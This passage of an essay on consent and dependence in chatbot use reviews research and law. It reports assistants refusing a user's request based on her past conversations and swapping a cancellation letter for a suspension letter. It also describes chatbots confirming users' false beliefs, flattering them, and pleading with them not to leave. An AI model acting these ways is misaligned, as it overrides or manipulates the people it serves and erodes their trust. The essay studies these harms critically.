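It would help to know whether people still accept an AI's influence once they learn its aim, which is Colburn's test for whether a preference is one's own. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) reports a very small study of this question, without random assignment. For a month, 22 adults chatted with a companion chatbot that followed a conversational strategy they didn't know about. When the researchers then showed them the strategy and the profile the chatbot had built of them, some felt more in control, while others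 were disenchanted and felt manipulated. The influence therefore passed Colburn's test for only some participants, and none could have applied the test before the researchers disclosed the strategy.

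## Records of real use and users' own accounts

In the experiments, researchers chose the AI, the topics and the schedule, whereas Maya and Daniel chose their own. Company records show what people ask for when nobody has set them a task, and users' own accounts show what they think of the results. Researchers can't use either to separate the effects of an AI from the characteristics of the people who use it heavily. But both include people a four-week trial would rarely reach, such as those who have tried to give up a chatbot and failed.

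### Three kinds of distortion

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values.

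Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only degraded scrubland, which distorts her beliefs. It might press her, without her noticing, to put economic needs above the forest she cares about, which distorts her value judgment. Or her beliefs and values might be undistorted, but she lets the assistant write her public comment because she is short of time. If the comment doesn't express her position, her action is distorted.

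Disempowerment in this sense is narrower than dependence. People who rely on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars have lost a skill, but they aren't disempowered. Deferring to someone isn't disempowering in itself, since adults sometimes hand authority to others voluntarily. The definition leaves the circularity problem unsolved. Sharma and colleagues measure actions against a person's deeper values rather than her passing preferences, but if two years with an assistant have changed Maya's deeper values, her actions may fit the new ones.

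A transcript rarely reveals what somebody values, so the researchers mostly measured *potential* disempowerment. They compare it to visiting a doctor, who controls the prescriptions and explains the illness. The patient could therefore easily end up with a treatment that doesn't suit her, but whether she does depends on how the doctor behaves. Similarly, a conversation has potential for belief distortion if the assistant confirms a doubtful belief, and for the other two kinds if the user hands over moral judgments or personal decisions. The researchers counted disempowerment as *actualized* when the conversation contained signs that it had happened, such as the user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

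### How often Claude's users met them

A small Claude model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion. For example, regularly using an AI as a judge of right and wrong counted as moderate, and systematically leaving moral judgment to it as severe. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of groups of similar conversations.

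Severe potential for belief distortion was the most common of the three severe kinds, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 a day.

The rate varied widely by topic. Software development made up about 40% of use, and less than 1% of those conversations had moderate or severe potential for any kind of distortion. The figure was about 5% each for health and for society and culture, and about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, the category that includes Maya's question about her sister.

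When Claude distorted beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing with users and seldom by making things up. It agreed with some users who believed their families or the secret services were watching them. More often, the doubtful belief was about what another person thought or felt. In conversations about values, Claude labeled people's partners "toxic" or "narcissistic". In conversations about actions, it wrote complete romantic messages, including emojis, and specified how many hours to wait before sending them.

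Users generally asked the assistant whether they had been wrong or what they should say, and they seldom disputed the answer. This supports the argument from consent, because nobody forced a verdict on them. But someone who asks for an opinion has agreed only to hear one, and may not know that the assistant would have taken her side regardless, as it did in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

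The figures are rough. In tests, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. That is a loose standard, because many of the results depend on the difference between mild and moderate, which are adjacent levels. The study also covers only one company's product, and most of the conversations were with a model that is now a year old.

A more basic limitation is that the researchers examined each conversation separately. If Maya's conversations had been among them, they would have rated the message to her landlord "none" and the question about the job offer perhaps "moderate". No single transcript contains the change over two years. For the same reason, the absence of actualized distortion of value judgments in the December sample is weak evidence that none occurred. The researchers point out that people can lose themselves in a relationship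 for years before they realize it. Their method could detect a change of values only if the user noticed it and told Claude in the same conversation.

The researchers also rated more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 on which users had given feedback. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over that period, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift toward personal questions can't fully explain the increase. New Claude models came out around then, but users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. Another possibility is that the models made fewer plain mistakes, so people sent less feedback about them and personal conversations became a larger share of the sample. The researchers could not tell which of these mattered most.

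### Approval and regret

Claude's users can rate a response with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received a larger share of thumbs up than average. Among rated conversations in which distortion had apparently happened, Sharma and colleagues found that approval was still above average when people had come to believe something false, but well below average when they had acted or judged against their own values. Typically, these people had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, and then came back upset. Some said "It wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition."

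Approval and regret give different evidence about consent. A thumbs up suggests that the user accepted what she was given, as far as she understood it, and saw nothing objectionable in how she got it. Regret may show that she hadn't understood something, or that the choice didn't express what Feinberg called her settled values. The remark about intuition suggests the second. The same user can feel both without contradiction, since she may approve of a message before sending it and regret it once she has the reply.

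Regret doesn't prove that a choice was involuntary, as Arneson's point about older smokers shows. A man whose AI-written apology goes badly might have regretted his own clumsy version just as much. The low approval for distorted actions is also partly a result of the method, because regret was one of the main signs the researchers used to identify them. Someone who sent Claude's message and was happy with the result wouldn't have counted as a case. The finding therefore doesn't show that people who act on AI-written messages usually regret it. In the December sample, only 0.018% of conversations contained signs of a distorted action, though people who regret a message may never tell the assistant.

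The high approval from people with distorted beliefs is the more worrying result. Some of them had ended relationships, moved house or filed documents because of a conspiracy that Claude had confirmed, and most still believed in it. They have no reason to complain while the belief lasts, so a company that waited for regret would miss most of these cases. Such distortion, at 0.048% of conversations, was also more common than the regretted kind.

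Sharma and colleagues suggest that the approval ratings may instead reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Many people find decisions tiring and are happy to let someone else make them. If the ratings reflect that desire, users were getting what they wanted, and an assistant that kept handing questions back would frustrate a legitimate wish. The ratings can't show which interpretation is right, because people would approve in either case. No one knows how the same users would have rated a reply that helped them work out their own view.

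Researchers could ask people in advance, at a calm moment, how much of their decision-making they want to hand over, and then compare their answers with what they do. Some would probably say "a great deal" and mean it. Even so, a thumbs up on one conversation shows only that the user wanted someone else to settle one quarrel, which is a much smaller wish than wanting to stop settling quarrels oneself.

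### What a preference model rewards

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models, which score answers during training, would favor disempowering answers. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations in which such an answer was possible, and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. A current model then wrote 32 answers to each, and another model was used to identify the disempowering ones, such as an answer that told the user what to value instead of asking about the user's own values.

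The test used best-of-N sampling, in which the preference model scores N answers to the same question and the researchers keep the one with the highest score. Raising N has an effect similar to training harder on those scores. Suppose a share q of the answers to some question are disempowering, and each answer is an independent draw. The chance that the chosen answer is disempowering would be

- q, if the preference model is indifferent
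- qᴺ, if it always avoids disempowering answers
- 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ, if it always prefers them.

With q at one half and N at 4, these come to 50%, about 6% and about 94%.

Anthropic had trained its preference model to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting answers more strictly by the model's scores barely changed how common disempowering ones were. This is a better result than the users' ratings suggested, but it also means that training an assistant on these scores would do little to remove a disempowering habit it already had. The researchers chose the questions to provoke bad answers, and their grader was inconsistent, sometimes passing one of two nearly identical replies and failing the other. The test therefore shows how this preference model ranks answers in hard cases, but not how often such answers reach users.

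### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o shows what can happen when a company gives more weight to users' immediate approval. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

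OpenAI added users' ratings to the reward and also relied on users' approval in deciding to release the model. Its release checks included no test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Without such a test, the company had to weigh the doubts of some expert testers against the favorable reactions of users who had tried the model, and it gave more weight to the users' reactions.

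OpenAI later called this "the wrong call" and accepted responsibility for interpreting users' feedback correctly. This admission matters to the argument from consent because the company that had the approval data concluded that approval hadn't shown the product to be good for the people who approved. OpenAI also promised that problems with a model's behavior could block future releases even when user tests looked good.

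OpenAI also hadn't announced the update, because it expected the change to be subtle. Someone who asked ChatGPT for advice that Saturday had chosen to use it, but she had no choice about getting the more flattering version and no way of knowing that its feedback on her plans was now less reliable, so her continued use can't count as consent to the change.

The episode is weaker evidence about what caused the flattery, because OpenAI changed several things at once, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that the ratings probably amplified the problem, and that the model's memory of earlier conversations made it worse in some cases. Experiments that train models on simulated approval isolate the effect of feedback much better. The episode does show that such a model could pass a large company's ordinary checks and reach a product that, by OpenAI's count, 500 million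 people were using each week.

### What companies disclose

OpenAI says that when it tries out a new model on users, it measures thumbs ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and "usage patterns". It doesn't explain which patterns it looks for, or how much weight it gives each measure relative to accuracy or safety. A user can therefore learn that her reactions matter but not how much, which Maya would need to know to judge how far to trust the advice. X's published description of its feed is more specific about which reactions count, and Pinterest's researchers have said openly that they train for return visits.

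Companies have also begun to publish estimates of users' emotional attachment. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users, and 0.03% of messages, show signs of "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment". Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users would be 1.2 million people.

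OpenAI warns that such rare events are hard to measure, because a system that catches most of the real cases will also flag people who have no problem. Suppose 10 of 10,000 users are unhealthily attached. If the system finds 8 of them and wrongly flags 7 other users, the measured rate will be 0.15%, and nearly half of the 15 people flagged will be mistakes. If the system missed more cases and raised fewer false alarms, the same 0.15% could be an underestimate.

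The figure also depends on what OpenAI was looking for. Its guidelines describe an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. This would probably not include Maya, who only consults her assistant before most decisions. We also can't tell from a weekly figure whether the same people are attached month after month.

OpenAI also reported in *Helping people when they need it most* that GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, did better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. By October, OpenAI estimated that a further update had led to about 80% fewer responses that fell short of its guidelines on reliance. Clinicians who compared answers in difficult conversations about reliance found 42% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o. The clinicians didn't always agree on what a good answer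 was, and all these figures describe the model's answers, not whether users became less attached.

An earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did ask users how they were doing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it combined a survey of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users with a month-long study of 981 people, and that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more.

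Records of Claude conversations support the second explanation for at least some users. Sharma and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of conversations with signs of moderate or severe reliance came from people whose other sources of support had collapsed. Most of the rest came from people who had some human support, but with gaps. For someone with nobody else to ask, relying on an assistant may be the best choice available, but as with Feinberg's prisoner, the choice is voluntary only if we take the person's situation as given. The company didn't create that situation, although it may profit from it.

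### Calling oneself dependent

Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, asked 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used AI chatbots at least weekly whether they felt dependent on them. About a quarter (74) agreed that they were dependent. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship. The others mostly depended on them for schoolwork, programming, decisions and help with their feelings.

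The same 74 people then answered questions from existing scales of AI dependence, and on average they scored as not dependent. They typically disagreed strongly that losing access would be unbearable. They used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the rest of the sample, but session length didn't distinguish the two groups.

Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales, which draw heavily on addiction research, miss what young people mean by dependence. This is plausible because many of the written answers described a loss of ability rather than a craving. One programmer had noticed his skills fading as he reviewed more code and wrote less. Another participant knew that she could learn things unaided but wrote, "I almost feel helpless sometimes without an AI chatbot." If dependence is reliance that would be hard or harmful to give up, a person can be dependent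 without feeling distress when the service is down. But some participants may have meant only that they used chatbots a lot.

These young adults knew far more about their situation than Maya did. Some said they learned less when AI did their assignments, but they used it anyway because their grades improved or they wanted to get the work over with. Feinberg would call this voluntary, however unwise. The programmer's case is less clear, because he also felt a general pressure to move faster, which made hours of unaided work seem a poor use of time. An employee who would fall behind colleagues by refusing AI has less choice than a student who gives up practice for convenience.

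As a group, the people who called themselves dependent were also more excited by chatbots than the others and keener to use them in daily life and at work. So calling oneself dependent isn't necessarily a complaint. A single questionnaire can't show whether the enthusiasm led to the dependence or grew out of it. The sample came from a newsletter for interns and a website for paid survey participants, so the figure of a quarter is not an estimate for young adults in general.

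### Noticing the influence

People can hardly endorse an influence they haven't noticed. For *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 regular chatbot users, all under 30, and showed each 11 short scenes. Every scene had two replies to the same request, one of which contained a manipulative element, and the interviewer asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive.

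| Manipulative element | Noticed by (of 34) |
|---|---|
| Sexual or emotional intimacy with a child | 31 |
| Unrequested product recommendations | 31 |
| Posing as a licensed counselor | 29 |
| Needlessly long answers | 19 |
| Excessive flattery | 17 |
| Hiding where its information came from | 15 |

Participants found the manipulative elements that broke a strong social rule or seemed to serve an advertiser, but often missed those that resembled a chatbot's normal politeness. People who rated their knowledge of AI highly didn't do consistently better. People probably notice less in everyday use, because they have no neutral reply to compare and nobody is asking them to look for manipulation. Training on approval tends to produce flattery, and half the participants missed it even with both replies in front of them.

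Most people who recognized an element as manipulative wanted to resist it. A smaller group accepted it or even preferred it to the neutral reply, because they found it comforting, convenient or entertaining. They come closest to consenting to the influence itself, since they recognized the influence and still accepted or preferred it. But they were judging a reply to somebody else, in a scene that took a minute to read, so their preference doesn't amount to agreeing to years of flattering answers.

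Knowing that a chatbot isn't real doesn't always weaken a user's attachment to it. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analyzed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions. A language model had classified the posts as probably written by teenagers. One writer knew the chatbot wasn't real but still felt guilty about being interested in somebody at school, because it seemed to hurt the chatbot. Some characters acted upset when users said they would be away. Daniel's app does the same, and on this evidence his understanding of how it works may protect him less than one would hope.

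Other posts defended the companions. Some writers had used them to cope with distress when no adult was available, or to try out new pronouns before using them with other people. One objected that age restrictions had removed something that helped with their mental health. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many attached users protested that the company restored the older model for paying customers. Protests like these are strong evidence that people wanted the product, but weaker evidence that it was good for them.

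Paying has the same ambiguity. A subscription normally suggests that a customer thinks the product is worth the price, but one writer kept renewing because losing the companion felt unbearable. Namvarpour and colleagues point out that the company controls the price and the character's memory and personality, so an attached user must accept its terms. The argument from consent starts from what adults may choose, so it only partly covers these accounts. The researchers could only infer that the writers were minors, but if they were, most people would want stronger protection for them, however sincerely they approved.

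### Trying to stop

A failed attempt to quit is better evidence of compulsion than any amount of use, because it shows that the person wanted to stop. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) draws on 334 Reddit entries, written up to April 2025, in which people described their own use of chatbots as addictive. In 125 entries they were absorbed in fictional worlds they played out with the chatbot, in 86 they were attached to it as a companion, and in 13 they couldn't stop asking it questions. The remaining entries didn't fit a type.

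Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described chatbots dominating the person's thoughts, 32% a conflict with work, school or other duties, and 23% a relapse after trying to cut down. One person kept deleting and reinstalling the app. Another repeatedly deleted their account and chats without managing to stop using ChatGPT. These people resemble Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who wants the drug but wishes he didn't. Their continued use is poor evidence of consent, although a company's usage figures would count it like anyone else's.

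Some people did stop. Users rated simply cutting down or quitting as helpful in 13 entries and unhelpful in 15. People who missed the fictional worlds did much better with a substitute such as writing stories or taking up a hobby, which helped in 18 of 19 cases. Among those who tried spending more time with other people, it helped all four who were attached to a companion but none of the three who were absorbed in fiction. The numbers are tiny, but many of these users seem to have been able to resist when they had something else that met the same need. If so, their use was not compulsive by Feinberg's standard, though it was plainly hard to give up.

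Companies can make it harder to leave their apps. When someone tried to delete an account with Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, the app warned that they would lose "the love that we shared". One user found this manipulative and suspected that it would make children change their minds. Because the warning is part of the app's design, the intention behind it is easier to find than the intention behind a plea that a model learned in training.

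### The dispute over addiction

Whether any of this is addiction is disputed. Shen and colleagues argue that it is, because the posts describe five of the six components on an established list for behavioral addiction. By that list, the activity dominates a person's thoughts, changes their mood and conflicts with the rest of their life. They feel bad without it and relapse when they try to stop. Shen and colleagues did not count the sixth component, a need for more and more of the activity, among the symptoms.

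Ciudad-Fernández, Von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, reviewed earlier studies and questioned the idea of "ChatGPT addiction" because they found too little evidence of real harm or impaired functioning. Shen and colleagues reply with accounts of neglected schoolwork, lost interest in other activities and failed attempts to quit. Another concern is that researchers who apply the symptoms of drug addiction to chatbot use may treat ordinary use as an illness. Milton and colleagues' results are a further reason for caution, because the addiction-based scales did not identify the people who thought they were dependent.

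The Reddit posts can't settle the dispute because of how they were selected. Shen and colleagues searched for words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession", then kept only the entries in which people reported the problem in themselves. Posts selected this way were likely to describe symptoms of addiction, and we can't use their number to estimate how common the problem is. Contented users rarely write on forums about quitting, and people who left without difficulty may never have posted.

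A post is also much weaker evidence than a diagnosis. The World Health Organization recognizes gaming disorder only when a person has lost control over gaming, puts it ahead of other interests and continues despite the harm, typically over 12 months. No clinician examined the people who posted, and depression or loneliness may explain some of the problems they blamed on chatbots. Several had struggled with excessive daydreaming long before they started using chatbots.

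The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Studies haven't established addiction, but some people may still be addicted. Dozens of sincere accounts of failed attempts to cut down are good evidence that some people have lost control of their use, though how many is unknown. The critics are right that nobody should assume the typical user is compulsive.

The addiction label matters to consent mainly when compulsion is the supposed defect. The users whose false beliefs Claude confirmed, the customers whom OpenAI did not tell about a more flattering model, and the interviewees who mistook flattery for politeness all lacked information relevant to what they were accepting. Their consent would be open to question even if the critics were right and none of them was addicted.

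## Disclosure, user control and legal limits

A safeguard can make a choice more voluntary only if it addresses what made the choice less voluntary. People who don't know how a system influences them need information, while those who know and still can't stop need a way to decide at a calmer moment. Daniel, for example, already knows he is talking to a program and stays up anyway, so a notice telling him so wouldn't help. If a company has trained its product on momentary approval, neither remedy will help much until the company starts measuring something else.

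### Telling people about the influence

In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), the economist George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, which records the treatments someone wants if they become too ill to say. The form came with an answer already selected. The researchers told some people about this default before they began, and others afterwards, with a chance to revise their answers. The default still influenced both groups.

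In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues found that labeling AI-written arguments about public policies did not significantly change how persuasive they were. They showed the arguments to about 1,600 Americans, telling some that an AI had written them, telling others that a human expert had, and giving the rest no label. The arguments moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average.

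These results have two possible readings. People who know about a default may keep it because it is a sensible answer, and an argument is no worse because a machine wrote it. On that reading, the influence passes Colburn's test, since it persists when people know about it. But the results would look the same if people wanted to correct for the influence and couldn't. To correct for a default, people have to know what they would have chosen without it, and they can't learn that from a warning.

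The label may also have disclosed the wrong fact, that the chatbot was an AI. The people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments needed to know that it would side with them regardless. The law has so far concentrated on the same, less useful fact. The EU now requires AI providers to make clear when people are talking to a machine. News Decoder's *How hard can it be to break up with a bot?* asks whether that will get anyone to stop talking to one.

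Maya would learn more from knowing what her assistant's developer rewards. Anderson and colleagues want providers to state whether each mode of an assistant is optimized for engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes, and to publish whether each new release has become more affirming in the same test conversations. These disclosures would have warned ChatGPT's users about the April 2025 update. Flattery probably would still have influenced them, but they could have gone elsewhere for advice. In De Freitas and colleagues' last experiment, people who felt manipulated by a farewell message were more inclined to stop using the app. That is a reason to expect that disclosure will work mainly by helping people leave, and that companies will therefore word it vaguely.

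### Switches and advance commitments

Daniel needs a limit that he sets in the afternoon and can't remove at half past eleven at night. A limit he could lift with one tap would barely restrain him, but a permanent one would give his afternoon decision too much power over a night when a friend is in trouble and he wants help finding the words. A reasonable compromise is to let him change the limit whenever he likes, with the change taking effect the next day. Feinberg would not object to this mild form of self-binding, because Daniel chooses it himself. Smartphone users studied by Allcott and colleagues made real use of a similar tool, so there is some demand for such limits.

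Limits help only people who think they have a problem. Maya wouldn't set one, because she is happy with her habit. She might use a different control that Anderson and colleagues propose, which lets the user choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does what she asks, a collaborator that thinks with her, or a coach that challenges her. If Maya had picked the coach in her first week, the assistant might have asked what she thought about the job offer before giving its own view. She could still overrule it or change the mode.

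Default settings matter a lot because people tend to keep them, as they did in the organ donation experiment. Having engagement features on by default will leave many people with features they wouldn't have picked, while having them off by default will leave many without features they would have wanted. A third option is to make everyone choose once at the start, as the donation form without a default did. This takes a few seconds and doesn't exploit people's inertia, although new users won't yet know much about what they are choosing.

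### Asking later, and asking what people want to want

Ratings collected weeks later address the problem that users may approve of answers in the moment and regret them afterwards. Anderson and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. A comforting answer such as "They're probably just busy" may earn a good rating every time. After two months the user may wish she had faced the truth sooner, but none of the ratings she gave at the time will have recorded that.

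Developers could use later outcomes in several ways, at very different costs.

- The cheapest is to score single replies for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to consider the other person's point of view. Somebody would first have to check that these features predict good outcomes.
- A developer can train a second model to predict, from the first part of a conversation, how things will turn out. A few late reports can then guide the scoring of many replies.
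- The most expensive is to collect outcomes over time and train the assistant to prefer whole conversations that people regret less.

Anderson and colleagues would start with voluntary follow-ups, using them first for evaluation and for training only once researchers have validated them. But people who have quit the app in disgust are unlikely to answer. Later ratings also miss changes in what users want. Alice, whose assistant reassured her until she stopped caring about her diet, would still say she was satisfied, so researchers have to ask her about something other than satisfaction, such as what she now eats.

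Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, focus on people's preferences about their own preferences. In their terms, someone who enjoys a film and is happy to enjoy it has a "righteous pleasure", while someone who wishes she didn't enjoy it has a guilty one. Both watch to the end, so a system that uses only behavioral data can't distinguish them. A penalty on "unnatural" changes of taste, like the one Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested in simulation, can't make the distinction either, because some people welcome a change that a recommender has caused.

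To learn the difference, the system has to ask. Suppose it has inferred from a woman's viewing that she likes 1970s musicals.

1. It tells her so and shows her the films that led it to this conclusion.
2. She confirms the taste or disowns it.
3. If she disowns it, the system treats those evenings as an anomaly and doesn't build on them.
4. Before recommending something likely to change her tastes, it tells her how and asks whether she minds. Ashton and Franklin call this preference-change consent, and compare it to the ratings that warn people about a film's content before they watch.

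The last step requires the system to predict how a recommendation will change a person. Researchers have done this for simulated users with simple tastes, but predicting how two years of advice will change Maya is much harder.

A platform might not want to know whether users are glad they watched what it showed them. Suppose 30% of people shown a clip of strangers arguing watch it, and 20% of those viewers are glad later. For a short language lesson, 20% watch and 80% of those are glad. If 1,000 people are shown each, the clip gets 300 viewers, 60 of whom are glad they watched, and the lesson gets 200, 160 of whom are glad. A recommender designed to follow people's considered wishes would show the lesson, but if advertisers pay by the viewing, that costs the platform a third of the revenue it would get from the clip. Chat assistants sold by subscription have a weaker form of the same conflict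 because, as Anderson and colleagues point out, retention targets reward further conversation even when less would be better for the user.

A recommender could also change a user's meta-preferences until she approves of the tastes it is steering her toward, and so satisfy every rule about respecting them. Ashton and Franklin concede this and say that nobody knows how easy it would be. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. For example, a burger restaurant across the road changes what you want for lunch but not your wish to be healthy. That stability is plausible over an afternoon but much less certain over years, so a note like the one Maya could have written before her first message is safer evidence.

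An assistant that knows which preferences a user would like to have may also start enforcing them. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) collects public complaints about assistants that used earlier conversations against a user's present request. One assistant refused to write another image prompt because the user had already announced several "final" attempts that day, which it took as a sign of procrastination. In an experiment with 360 people, some had an assistant that replaced a cancellation letter with one that only suspended the arrangement. Three quarters of that group sent the replacement, including 11 people whose final stated intention was to cancel.

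Yang distinguishes interventions by whether the user authorized them. If Daniel tells the app in the afternoon to stop talking to him at half past eleven, it may hold him to that. If the app infers from his history that he would be better off in bed and refuses to talk, Daniel hasn't made that decision, even if the inference is right.

### Consent that people have to renew

People usually consent to software once, by ticking a box to dismiss it. Emmie Hine's *Informed Digital Consent for Use of AI Systems* proposes a stricter model, taken from the rules on sexual consent at many American universities. Consent must be affirmative, so nobody may badger people into it or make it a condition of using a service that would work without the AI. It must also be informed, and users should show that they understand what they are accepting, perhaps by completing a short course. Consent covers a specific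 activity, so a changed activity needs new consent. People can withdraw consent at any time.

Hine adds a duty to warn. If a platform notices that a user is becoming more polarized, it should tell them and invite them to reconsider, even if it disclosed the risk at the start. Her reason is that agreeing to use a service that carries a risk does not mean agreeing to the harm. The maxim *volenti non fit injuria* (no wrong is done to someone who consents) therefore needs a qualification. A boxer who consents to fair punches can still complain if his opponent's trainer saw that he was concussed and kept quiet because the crowd was enjoying the fight.

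The practical obstacles are large, and Hine describes many of them. A course would have to suit billions of people with different languages and schooling, and Google can change its search ranking several times a month, too often to re-educate everyone each time. She suggests yearly refreshers, with more for riskier services, and an independent body to write the courses and fine offenders. She compares the courses to driver's education, including the gory films of real accidents that some American states have shown learners. Feinberg had much the same idea for motorcyclists.

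The sexual consent model suits influence that builds up slowly better than a single click does, but its requirement that consent be specific is hard to apply. Sexual consent is given to particular acts, and dependence is not an act. Maya went from having the assistant draft messages to asking it whether she should send them, and then to asking it about job offers. She started each new activity herself, so the assistant had no obvious moment to ask for consent. A developer could still define such moments, and a good one would be the first time she asked for a decision instead of a draft.

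The value of renewed consent also depends on what the user compares her present state with. In the earlier example, the importance Maya gives to deciding for herself falls by 4 points a month, and she would object to a fall of more than 10. If a refresher every three months shows her only the latest month's change, she sees a fall of 4 and renews every time for two years. If it shows her the change since she began, she sees a fall of 12 at the first refresher and objects. Renewed consent is therefore worth much more when the record goes back to the beginning. Nobody can measure this importance in points, but the company has data on the share of her decisions that she took to the assistant, which would be a workable substitute.

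Withdrawing consent is hardest for the people who most need to withdraw it. Hine cites a principle in EU data protection law that consent isn't free if a person can't withdraw it "without detriment". Someone who can no longer decide about a job offer without the AI will suffer a good deal by withdrawing. Taken literally, the principle implies that severe enough dependence invalidates the continuing consent that is supposed to justify it. That seems too strong, since it would also cast doubt on people's consent to taking insulin. But the principle does suggest that a company relying on renewed consent owes users a tolerable way to stop, for instance by handing decisions back gradually.

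### What the law requires now

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only under three conditions. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must cause them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely. Because the first ban covers effects as well as aims, it can apply to systems whose makers intended no harm, though the word "purposefully" leaves room to argue about whether it covers a plea that a system generated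 and no person wrote. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, observes that the drafters didn't have relationships with chatbots in mind.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, which has no such threshold of harm, forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to decide freely. But the Act defines a platform as a service that spreads its users' content to the public, which a private chat does not do. The article also does not apply to practices that consumer or data protection law already covers.

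The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on November 11, would fill that gap. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal's ban on manipulative interfaces would bind every trader with an online interface, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

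Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that continuing to use a service would count as a "transactional decision" under the proposal. This definition may be the proposal's most important sentence for consent, because the law would then treat Daniel's forty minutes as something a company can obtain unfairly, even though he bought nothing. They also welcome the proposal's recognition that a person's circumstances can make them vulnerable. But the circumstances must be "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", and ordinary loneliness late at night might not qualify.

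Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, including autoplay, streaks and some AI interactions. According to 东方财富网's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese news report on a leaked draft, the features adults could turn off include AI that simulates a personal relationship to keep people talking. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that companies would mostly just have to provide the off switch. The Commission considered having such features off by default but decided against it, partly to avoid disrupting business models and consumers' experience. Yet 58% of the people who supported EU action in its consultation preferred to opt in, though they were hardly a random sample. Domínguez de Olazábal's comparison with cookie banners is apt, because the companies that designed the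 refuse button on those banners also stood to lose when users refused.

A companion proposal, the EU KIDS Act of September 2026, comes closest to dealing with slow influence. Providers of chatbots that minors can use would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", and to assess the risk before release. By default, the chatbot could not reuse what a child had said in earlier conversations, except for safety. Roeingh sees the logic, because a chatbot that remembers yesterday's quarrel and says it missed the child can build reliance through messages that are each harmless. He also sees a gap, because the proposal doesn't expressly address training, where much of this behavior originates. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to put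 "addictive design" into operative provisions.

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a published procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Before passing the bill, legislators removed a clause against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals. People harmed by a violation can sue without waiting for a regulator. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) describes this right to sue as a significant pressure on the industry.

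| Law | Status | What it would do about the plea to Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | In force | Little, unless the late nights add up to significant harm |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | In force | Probably nothing, because a private chat is not an online platform |
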